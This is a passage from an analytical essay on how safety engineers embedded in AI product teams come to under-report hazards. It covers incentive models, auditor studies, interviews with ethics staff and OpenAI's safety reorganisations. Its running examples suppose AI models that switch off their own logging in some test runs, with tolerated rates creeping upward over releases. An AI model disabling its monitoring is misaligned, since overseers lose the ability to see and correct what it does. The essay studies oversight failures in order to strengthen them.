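| The same, and a bad review hurts her half as much | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.75 |

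Low odds of detection matter a great deal in AI safety, where even a visible incident may be hard to trace to one person's decision. In this example, doubt about the evidence matters even more, because it weakens both the safety engineer's conviction and her fear of blame, while a report that may be wrong annoys the product manager as much as a well-supported one. The four logging transcripts were doubtful evidence of this kind.

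Short job tenures can make her more or less likely to go along with the product manager. If she will probably have left when the problem surfaces, she has less blame to fear. But a bad review also matters less to someone who is leaving, and in the last row of the table this second effect is larger. It may not be if her next employer is likely to ask the product manager about her. *Set up for a Fall* describes studies in which Westphal and Stern found that managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were more likely to get his recommendation for a board seat at another firm.

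The rule also shows which problems go unreported. With the starting figures, an engineer whose product manager controls 80% of her review reports a problem only if her conviction exceeds 11. She would still report a terrible problem with a *v* of 50, but not moderate or uncertain ones, some of which are serious but don't yet look it. In signal detection terms, career dependence raises her threshold without changing her sensitivity.

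Few people do this calculation consciously, and the engineer's choice depends on what she believes *λ* to be. A product manager who would never punish an honest report gets the same silence as one who would, if she can't tell which he is. The rule applies only to an engineer who knows the problem is serious and keeps quiet. If she sincerely comes to believe it is minor, *v* has fallen for reasons the rule does not explain.

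### How much would a reward for reporting have to be?

A company could also reward the safety engineer for reporting. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model that shows how large such a reward must be. In the model, an owner can't see how productive a worker is, so she hires a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which he can hide but can't forge. A highly productive worker wants him to hide it, because the owner will pay more if she thinks the job is hard. The worker therefore has a reason to offer the supervisor something in return for hiding it.

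Let Δ be what the worker stands to lose if the supervisor reports. The worker would give up to Δ for his silence. However, a favour may be worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the person who gives it. Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, writes this as a fraction *k* between 0 and 1: a favour that costs *b* is worth *kb* to the supervisor. He can therefore gain at most *k*Δ by staying silent, and the owner has to offer him at least that much to report:

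reward ≥ *k*Δ

In an AI company, the company is the owner, the host team is the worker and the embedded engineer is the supervisor. Suppose a delay would reduce the team's bonuses and reputation by 30 units. A reward of 3 is enough if *k* is 0.1, but it has to be 24 if *k* is 0.8.

Among people who work together every day, *k* is probably high. A stranger who wants an inspector to stay silent can offer little except a bribe, which is illegal, leaves traces and requires trust that the two don't have. A colleague can fix a safety engineer's broken test environment the same afternoon, praise her in the peer comments, put her name on the launch announcement or give her an interesting project next quarter. These favours take him little effort, she values them, and they are a normal part of working together. Because they see each other every day, each can also rely on the other to return a favour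 without either mentioning it.

Favours of this kind can keep her quiet even if the product manager has little control over her review. Suppose *λ* is only 0.2, so that she loses 4 in career terms by reporting and, as before, 10 by staying silent. She then reports. But if Δ is 15 and *k* is 0.6, she also gives up favours worth 9 by reporting, which brings her total loss to 13. The company would then have to add a reward of more than 3 to get her to report.

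Rewards also work worst where favours pass most easily. Cont models a supervisor who can make mistakes and derives how accurate his reports must be for the owner to gain by paying for them. Suppose he finds evidence half the time. If a favour loses half its value in passing, his evidence has to be right more than about 73% of the time. If it loses nothing, paying a fallible supervisor is never worthwhile, and the owner does better to change the worker's contract so that less depends on the report. OpenAI reduced Δ in a similar way in 2024, when it kept an older version of GPT-4o ready to launch.

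In Tirole's model, the supervisor has proof that she can hide but not forge. The logging transcripts fit this model well, because an engineer can leave them out of the launch file but can't easily invent them. Often, though, an engineer has only an opinion, such as whether the transcripts matter. Economists call this soft information because nobody can verify it. Cont finds that when a supervisor can make mistakes, the owner is worse off with soft information than with evidence the supervisor can hide but not forge. If the company pays for soft reports, it will also get objections from people who want the money.

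The supervisor can also agree not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. They found that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. That condition fits a list of automated tests fairly well, but not an open-ended search for new hazards. Cont mentions a case Dalton recorded in industry, where safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they would not see anything they would have to report. An embedded engineer can achieve the same thing without a call by putting off her review of part of the system until the next quarter.

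### Reporting what the manager already believes

Rewarding good reports is useful only if someone can tell which reports are good, and often that person is the manager. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers a reason to conform to the manager's opinion. In the version in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some number. An employee can estimate it more accurately the harder she works, and the boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, he can reward her only for coming close to his estimate. This is a sensible way to encourage effort, because careful work will usually bring her closer to his estimate than careless work, but guessing what he thinks will bring her closer still.

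An invented example shows how much difference this can make. A safety engineer and her product manager each estimate the share of runs in which a model switches off its logging. Her tests point to 12%, with a typical error of 1 percentage point. His own estimate has a typical error of 2 points. She gathers from his remarks that he thinks the share is about 6%, though she may have misjudged his estimate by 1 point.

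An honest engineer should give some weight to the product manager's view, since he knows the system. Statisticians weight each source by the inverse of its squared error. Measured against the truth, her tests have a squared error of 1 and his remarks have a squared error of 5 (4 from his estimate and 1 from her reading of it). She therefore gives her tests five-sixths of the weight and reports 11%.

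If the safety engineer wants to match the product manager's estimate, the weights on her tests and his remarks are reversed. His remarks are now the better guide, with a squared error of 1 compared with 5 for her tests, so she reports 7%.

She moved from 12% to 11% because she was persuaded, but her further move to 7% has nothing to do with better information, and if she keeps making such adjustments, it is capture. The manager will probably take her 7% as independent support for his 6%, although it mostly reflects his own opinion.

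Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether so that its staff stay honest, and that conformity is likely to lead to more centralised decisions. In his model, the boss can judge an estimate only against his own, so incentive pay mostly rewards agreement. Tirole's advice to reward reports applies to a different case, in which the supervisor hands over proof that the owner can check. That proof is worth paying for whatever the manager thinks.

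Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that the market corrects the problem, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He thought the real problem was in government, where that feedback is weak or absent. He has a point about defects that customers notice quickly. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days. But the market is poor at correcting rare hazards, because they may stay hidden through several profitable launches and then mostly harm people who never bought the product.

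### Who should choose and pay the checker?

The best causal evidence on this question comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with Gujarat's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the plant's wastewater and chimney emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

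Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably skipping some of them, even though the system had plenty of formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Nothing changed for 240 of them. The researchers assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that other plants reported paying. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came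 closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while back-checks at the plants found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

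The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants researchers assigned them to than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

The plants with the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

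In the reporting rule, random assignment and central payment reduced *λ*, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor or withhold his fee. The back-checks raised *q*, and the bonus for accuracy was the kind of reward Tirole described. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each separately.

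Auditors' readings at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, although its timing was not random. The higher fee alone was probably not enough, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in either case but reported more honestly only under the new one. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win him business if auditors were not assigned.

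A company that moves its embedded engineers' solid reporting line to the head of safety and changes nothing else would copy the trial's central payment and perhaps part of the assignment, but not the back-checks or the bonus. The trial gives no estimate of what that would achieve. Firms face the same choice with the financial controllers in their business units.

### From auditors to employees

Like the auditors in Gujarat, an engineer whose product manager writes her performance review depends on the person she judges. In one respect she is more dependent than they were, because an audit firm that loses one plant still has its other clients, while she has only one employer.

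A central safety function can protect an engineer from the product manager, but not from a chief executive who wants the launch just as much, because the head of safety works for the same employer. In the trial, by contrast, the money and the assignments came from outside the plants, and the reports went to a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off.

The auditors' work was also easier to check than a safety engineer's. A back-checker could measure the same chimney against the same limit, while two competent engineers can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether they matter. A company can rerun a test far more cheaply than it can send chemists to a factory, so back-checks should work well for results such as the number of runs in which a model disabled its logging. They are much less useful for checking an engineer's judgment about whether that number is acceptable.

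A non-randomised study of employees supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams inside a single credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The teams may have differed in other ways, such as skill or information, but the study suggests that closeness to the business can affect people's judgement even when they all work for the same firm.

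The auditors' misreporting was also cruder than most capture. Many of them must have known that their readings were false, so they could start telling the truth once it was in their interest. Duflo and colleagues mention an argument by Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, better incentives were enough to change what most auditors reported. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded engineer spends every working day with her team.

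## Why do loyalties shift even when nobody applies pressure?

An embedded engineer might have a head of safety who writes her review, a product manager who welcomes bad news, and no bonus that depends on the launch. Even so, after eighteen months on the model team, she may read the logging transcripts the way her teammates do. Psychologists would probably look first to her identification with the team to explain this, since identification requires neither a threat nor a reward.

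Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, helped bring this idea into the study of organisations. They define identification as a perception of oneness with a group, and someone who identifies with a group feels its successes and failures as her own. They argue that identification comes partly from the group's distinctiveness and prestige, and from an awareness of rival groups. A team racing a competitor to release a famous model has all of these.

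People also start to favour their own group easily. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reviews experiments in which researchers divided people into groups at random or by some trivial attribute. In one, participants gave more money to members of their own group and were less likely to punish them. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted trainees in their own platoon more than those in other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random.

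### Eighteen months in the model team

In her first week with a product team, a safety engineer says "your model" and writes down everything that seems odd to her. By the third month, she has rebuilt the test system with two colleagues and stayed until midnight before a release. She now says "our model", and if the next launch fails, some of her own work will be wasted.

She also picks up the team's vocabulary, because she can't work there without it. Suppose the team calls any run where a tool crashes a "flake". The word saves time and is usually accurate. But once somebody has labeled the four logging transcripts flakes, she has to reopen a question that everyone else considers closed to investigate them.

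The favours from colleagues that an embedded safety employee would lose by reporting can also change what she believes. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who met US Treasury officials in 2009 and came away with more sympathy for them. Waldman concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit he received was cookies.

The engineer will also want to avoid disappointing people she sees every day. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Kwak describes, a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not if their shifts seldom overlapped. The engineer's colleagues read what she writes and will still be there next week, but she doesn't know the people a bad model might harm.

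An embedded safety reviewer's fear of disappointing the product team may be exaggerated. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* asked experienced auditors to recall disagreements with the managers they audited. In most cases where the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship was unaffected or became stronger. Auditors may remember these disagreements more favorably than their clients do, but the finding suggests that some people keep quiet to protect relationships that disagreement would not have harmed.

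Open pressure might make an embedded safety engineer more careful. Smith School of Business describes a re-analysis of a 2003 experiment with American auditors. The more pressure they perceived from a client, the less willing they were to accept its aggressive accounting, and German auditors behaved similarly. Salterio, one of the researchers, said he had never met an auditor who wanted a bribe, but had met many "who really identify with client management". A friendly product manager may therefore be a greater danger to the engineer's judgement than one who applies open pressure.

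After eighteen months, most of what the engineer wrote down in her first week no longer seems odd to her. Some of this is real learning, since she now knows which oddities are harmless, but some may be a side effect of settling in. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, cite research showing that people who change roles often actively forget the old one to make the new one easier. An engineer who came from the central safety function may have forgotten some of the suspicions she had there.

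### Moral seduction, cultural capture and normalised deviance

Researchers have described this drift in three ways, and each explains something that the others miss.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) wrote about the auditors of Enron and similar companies. They think most professionals are unaware of the pressures that gradually build up on them to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is only just permissible. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, he and the client are hiding what they have done.

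This is a hypothesis, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues present it as one. It adds the reviewer's own record as an influence on later judgments. The engineer who files the logging result as minor in March has a reason to file a similar result as minor in June, even if she dislikes everyone on the team. The example also shows how a sincere mistake can turn into deliberate concealment without anyone deciding to be dishonest.

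They expect the escalation to be worst when honesty means an immediate loss and disappointed colleagues, while exposure is uncertain and far away. People who face a certain loss tend to gamble on avoiding it. An engineer who does this would report even less often than the rule in the last section predicts, because that rule assumes she weighs certain and possible losses evenly. But people also tend to exaggerate small chances of disaster, which is one reason they buy insurance, so the effect could go the other way when exposure is unlikely.

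Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" to explain why American financial regulators adopted so many of the banks' positions before the crisis of 2007–2009. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks. One of a bank's regular federal regulators replied, "No, I'm one of you," when an executive at the bank mistook the regulator for a visitor from the new consumer bureau.

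The account of moral seduction mainly leaves out status. In one experiment Kwak cites, researchers labeled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact almost at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In an AI company, the people who train the models probably have more prestige than the people who test them. If a model trainer tells the engineer why the logging tool crashed, and she can't check his explanation herself, she may accept it because of his reputation. Kwak expects such influences to be strongest when an issue is complex and an agency has little capacity to examine it.

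He admits that cultural capture is very hard to prove, because people always have several possible reasons for what they believe. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes this again to critics who liked the idea but asked for evidence. The banks also had plausible arguments that famous economists supported, so a regulator who agreed may simply have been persuaded.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The term describes how a group gets a result outside its limits, finds a reason to accept it, and sees no harm follow. The accepted result then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

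Suppose the model team accepts that a model switches off its logging in 2% of runs. For each later release, the team tolerates up to 1.5 times the rate it last accepted, and each model reaches that limit. The rates are then 3%, 4.5%, 6.8%, 10.1% and 15.2%. After five releases, the team accepts more than seven times the original rate, although no single increase exceeded about five percentage points and the previous model had caused no trouble each time.

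Here the team's standard changes, which can happen without any conflict of interest. A new engineer who takes over has no earlier verdicts to defend, which is why Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recommend that companies change their audit firm on a fixed schedule. She also has no friends on the team yet. But she will find 10.1% in the files as the last accepted rate, and may approve 15.2% in her first month. Her own judgement has not shifted, so she isn't captured, but the result is the same as if she were.

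### What studies of auditors found

Auditors are the best-studied group in a similar position. They must know a client well to audit it properly, but they are supposed to judge it as an outsider would.

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that they did identify with their clients. Those who identified more were more likely to give in to the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors and those who identified more with their profession were less likely to do so. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found support for similar predictions among 141 auditors at smaller firms in Sweden.

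These surveys cannot establish causation. An auditor may identify with a client because its accounts have always been sound, in which case he is right to agree with it more often. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on objectivity. Similarly, an engineer may care deeply about the model team's success without seeing herself as a member of the team, although few people could keep the two apart for long.

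Experiments are better at showing cause. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. After nine people withdrew their answers, those told they worked for the company had approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

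The difference of eight percentage points is modest, but the auditors were only imagining their employer, and they had good reason to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". When they had to work out the correct accounting themselves, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

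The experiment also tested whether people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had suggested. Auditors who worked out their own answer first approved the company's accounts about as often as those who saw the company's version first. This result doesn't support having the engineer in the logging case write down her own reading of the transcripts before she hears her colleague's.

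Two further experiments tested whether people believe their own biased reports. In each, 112 people from Pittsburgh, mostly in their twenties, worked in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients and then gave the researchers a valuation that the clients never saw. The agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors.

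In the first of these two experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This $7.8 million gap was more than half of the panel's valuation. The agents suspected that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's.

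Neither pay nor closeness to the client explained the gap. In one experiment, agents received a flat fee, a share of the gains, or the hope of future business, and the type of incentive made no significant difference to their private valuations. In the other, all agents received a flat fee, but some never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides' private valuations again differed, by $5.2 million, but closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients were less biased on average, but that could be due to chance.

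Being on a side seems to have been enough. But a few minutes of conversation is very different from eighteen months in a team, so the result doesn't show that close relationships are harmless. The experiments may also exaggerate the danger to embedded staff, because the agents' job was to help one side, while a safety engineer's job is to be impartial. The $3 also gave the agents little reason to reconsider.

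The bias can also disappear. As the last section mentioned, Bazerman and others argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay objective. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, tested this with 44 pairs of students. In each pair, one student played a manager who could steal from investors, and the other played an auditor who had to predict how much. When managers could send friendly messages and build up a false reputation, auditors trusted them too much, and the managers stole more. In other sessions, King let the auditors get to know one another and told them that he would reveal which of them had caused the most damage. Their excess trust vanished, although their financial incentives were the same. Each version had only 11 pairs, but the result seriously challenges the claim that objectivity is impossible.

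The bond among King's auditors could counteract their bond with the managers. A professional identity may do the same, but perhaps only when people have it in mind. Bauer tested this on experienced auditors in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*. In an ambiguous case, auditors who identified more strongly with the client agreed with it more, unless Bauer had first reminded them that they were professionals. Auditors could come to identify with a client even when they were not familiar with it. A second experiment, with a clear-cut case and no such reminder, was inconclusive. If loyalties matter mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, embedded safety staff are vulnerable, because much of their evidence is ambiguous, like the four logging transcripts.

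### Why paying for honesty may not be enough

Better incentives can persuade an engineer to report a logging result as serious if she has knowingly been calling it minor. They are less likely to help if she sincerely thinks it is minor, because she already believes she is reporting honestly. Incentives worked in Gujarat, where much of the misreporting was probably deliberate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's agents also had an incentive to be accurate, but they did not know how far off they were. In the last experiment, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were.

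In an invented example, a company wants to hear about anything with at least a 20% chance of being a real problem. It gives the engineer 4 points for each correct flag and deducts 1 for each wrong one. At a 20% chance, she expects to gain 0.8 points and lose 0.8, so she should flag anything likelier. An impartial reader would put the logging result at 30%. She has come to see things as the team does and puts it at 10%, so she expects to gain 0.4 points and lose 0.9, and she doesn't flag it.

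The company can get this report by raising the reward above 9 points, but it would have to know how biased she is to choose that figure. An unbiased engineer on the same terms would flag everything with more than a 10% chance, and the team would soon stop reading her reports.

Incentives can still help indirectly. A reward for accuracy may lead the engineer to reread the transcripts, and back-checks may show her that she misses more than she thought. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues believe that people reason more self-critically when they have to answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess in advance. The engineer's situation usually doesn't meet the second condition, because she knows exactly what her product manager hopes to hear.

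Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has described this kind of self-deception in himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he writes that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT's release made this impossible. He was writing about his research career, not about working as an embedded safety engineer.

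When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led safeguards research, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including "within myself" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). He led a research group, so he wasn't describing life in a product team either. Both men wrote after changing course, when people may judge their earlier selves too harshly. Their statements illustrate how such reasoning feels in hindsight, but they can't show how common it is.

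### Do strong convictions protect safety staff?

People who take safety jobs at AI companies often do so because they fear what AI might do, so they might hold out longer than an auditor who chose accounting for the salary. Bamber and Iyer's survey gives this objection some support, since auditors who identified more with their profession gave in less. AI staff also speak up in public. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

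But the letter was about the pace of a whole industry, and many people signed it. An engineer who objects to her own team's launch usually does so alone, and the person she disappoints may sit at the next desk. She could sign the letter one day and file the logging result as minor the next, because she can believe strongly that AI is dangerous without knowing whether these four transcripts show a danger.

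The evidence from auditing is also mixed. Bauer did not find that auditors with a stronger professional identity agreed less with the client, even when he reminded them of that identity. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that years of experience made no difference to auditors' answers, but Bamber and Iyer found that experience helped.

Strong convictions about safety probably do more to stop an engineer from staying silent about a problem she knows about than to keep her judgement unbiased, because silence troubles her only if she thinks there is something to report. Conviction may even make her more loyal, since someone who joined a company because she thought it was the most careful in the industry has a strong motive to believe that its launches are safe. And if the people with the strongest convictions resign first, a company that hired for conviction may gradually lose it.

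### The team or the company?

If loyalty to the company does more harm than loyalty to the host team, moving the engineer to a central safety function will achieve little.

In most of the research that Ashforth, Harrison and Corley review, people identify more with their team than with the whole organisation. They know their teammates, depend on them for their work, and have more influence in a small group. But people can identify more with the organisation if it has very high status, is under constant threat, is unique in some important way, or is highly centralised. A leading AI company has very high status, and its staff may well think that a competitor is about to overtake it.

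In an interview that Bengio quotes, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. This attitude seems to belong to the whole company, and someone in a central team could hold it just as easily as someone in a product team.

A company could measure loyalty to the host team and loyalty to the company separately by giving embedded, central and outside reviewers the same files and background information. Suppose the files contain 100 real problems, and all three groups raise equally few false alarms. Outsiders flag 80 problems, central staff 65 and embedded staff 60. Loyalty to the host team would then account for at most 5 of the missed problems, and loyalty to the company for up to 15. If central staff flagged 78 instead, nearly all of the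 gap between outsiders and embedded staff would come from loyalty to the host team. The comparison of two teams in a credit rating agency, described in the last section, could measure only the gap between embedded and central staff.

Which loyalty matters more probably depends on the decision. A central reviewer has no reason to favour a team that wants to ship a feature that could embarrass everyone else. But when the whole company is waiting for its flagship model, she may want the launch as much as the team does.

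The source of recognition also seems to matter. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley describe a study of a multinational in which support from an employee's immediate boss predicted identification with the local company but not with the multinational, while support from superiors at headquarters predicted the reverse. An embedded engineer who gets praise and career prospects from the head of safety may therefore stay more attached to the safety function.

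Loyalty to the company can even be useful. In a study of health care organisations, people who linked different groups worked less productively with other groups if they were loyal only to their own group. If they were also loyal to the organisation, loyalty to their own group helped. An engineer who cares about the company might likewise stop her team from shipping something that would damage its reputation. But like the market pressure that Block relied on, this works only for flaws that would soon embarrass the company.

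## What is known from inside AI companies?

Most of the evidence on loyalty comes from auditors and from volunteers in experiments. Two research teams have also interviewed people at technology firms who worked on what the firms called AI ethics or responsible AI, a kind of safety work that mostly meant looking for bias and other harm to users. Both teams asked how launches, metrics and performance reviews affected the work, and got fairly detailed answers. But neither set out to measure capture, and both did their fieldwork before the big AI labs took their present shape.

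### Explaining harm in clicks

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* is based on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. The researchers looked for people who worked closely with product, policy or legal teams and whose work directly affected AI products. Fourteen of the 26 did their responsible-AI work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

Safety staff embedded in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of the team's standard measures, such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). An engineer who finds that a system treats one group of users unfairly can warn the team that those users might leave. But if they have nowhere else to go, churn stays the same and the problem doesn't show up in any number the team follows.

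Interviewees also said that performance reviews took no account of responsible-AI work. Most commonly, their employers judged them on whether they brought in revenue. One interviewee said that many volunteers on the team struggled to fit the work into their reviews. In the earlier example of a forty-hour week, an engineer at such a company would get almost no credit for hazard search, and so would do it only out of conviction.

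The volunteers show that conviction can sustain this work for a while. In several cases, they investigated possible bias in models headed for release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. Some risked their careers to do this. But a few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

A data scientist who volunteered had noticed ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions. The data scientist's managers and the responsible-AI team had trouble communicating, and people "weren't open for scrutinization". This differs from capture because the data scientist still thought there were ethical problems.

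### Diplomats without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more. The paper calls these people "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal authority and had to win support by persuasion.

Most interviewees found product teams friendly but ran into trouble when their advice would have delayed a launch. Product managers controlled the time and the money, so an ethics worker who wanted a better data set sometimes had to ask them to pay for it out of the project's budget. Teams also tended to consult ethics staff after training a model but before releasing it, when changes were hardest to make. Interviewees had better experiences when a team involved them at the design stage, which fits the 2025 study of practitioners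 choosing between product ideas.

Metrics caused a similar problem. James (all names are pseudonyms), an intern at a company that made money from users' attention, worked on whether to slow users down to prevent harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by not slowing them down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Other interviewees offered engineers tools for measuring fairness. The engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could answer. An engineer who asks for a target score is trying to cooperate, but may stop asking whether the model is fair once he has one.

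Kate, a PhD student who had worked at several companies, said she got product teams to listen by picking up their jargon. She very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Kate adopted this vocabulary deliberately and kept her own goal, whereas the embedded engineers discussed in the last section may absorb their team's vocabulary without noticing how it affects their judgement. She could still have difficulty with a feature that users love but that harms other people, because that harm is hard to describe as a defect in the product.

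Persuasion also affected which teams ethics staff examined. They worked closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This was understandable given their limited time, but it meant a team could escape scrutiny by being unwelcoming. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said she was supposed to contact engineers but couldn't do so too often.

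Frequent reorganisations made the ethics staff's work harder because it depended on personal relationships. James had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues treat this as a problem, but its effect on capture is less clear. The US Forest Service moved its rangers around so that they wouldn't grow too close to the locals, and a company that reshuffles its teams every few months may accidentally get some of the same protection. But it also loses knowledge of the system, which is the main reason to embed safety staff.

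### What speaking up cost them

In the firms that Ali and colleagues studied, promotions depended on launches and on "North Star" metrics, the few numbers a company uses to guide its decisions. Sam, who had moved from a large technology company to a non-profit, said it had been risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Morgan, a former engineer, said sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

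Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he realised that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. In terms of the reporting rule from the section on performance reviews, he expected a large career loss *L* if he reported a problem and a troubled conscience *v* if he stayed silent. He avoided both by leaving, and a company that counts only objections would miss the one he might have raised had he stayed.

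Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds ran greater risks. They often mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. A well-known case like hers can affect people who have never met anyone involved, because what engineers report depends on how they think their managers would respond.

These interviews are good evidence that the pressures described in earlier sections exist in technology companies, but poor evidence that they change anyone's judgement. Dave, Sam and Morgan could all say what was wrong, and complained that they lacked the power to fix it. Many interviewees also belonged to dedicated ethics or trust-and-safety teams, so their experience is better evidence about working with product teams than about working inside one.

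### How OpenAI moved its safety staff

OpenAI has repeatedly disbanded safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and both its leaders left that month, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Miles Brundage, who led a team on policy for the company and society at large, left that October, according to Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026).

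By early April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had stopped overseeing safety and security directly to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relied on a report in The Information, adds that safety then went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president.

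The July reorganisation put Mia Glaese between Chen and the safety teams in the reporting line. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported that Glaese had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

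The disputed change to the Preparedness team came at the end of that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, reported that nobody seemed to have lost a job. Her main criticism was that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. That matters if a model is moderately worrying in several areas, because the person responsible for each area might reasonably pass it. Constantin later admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

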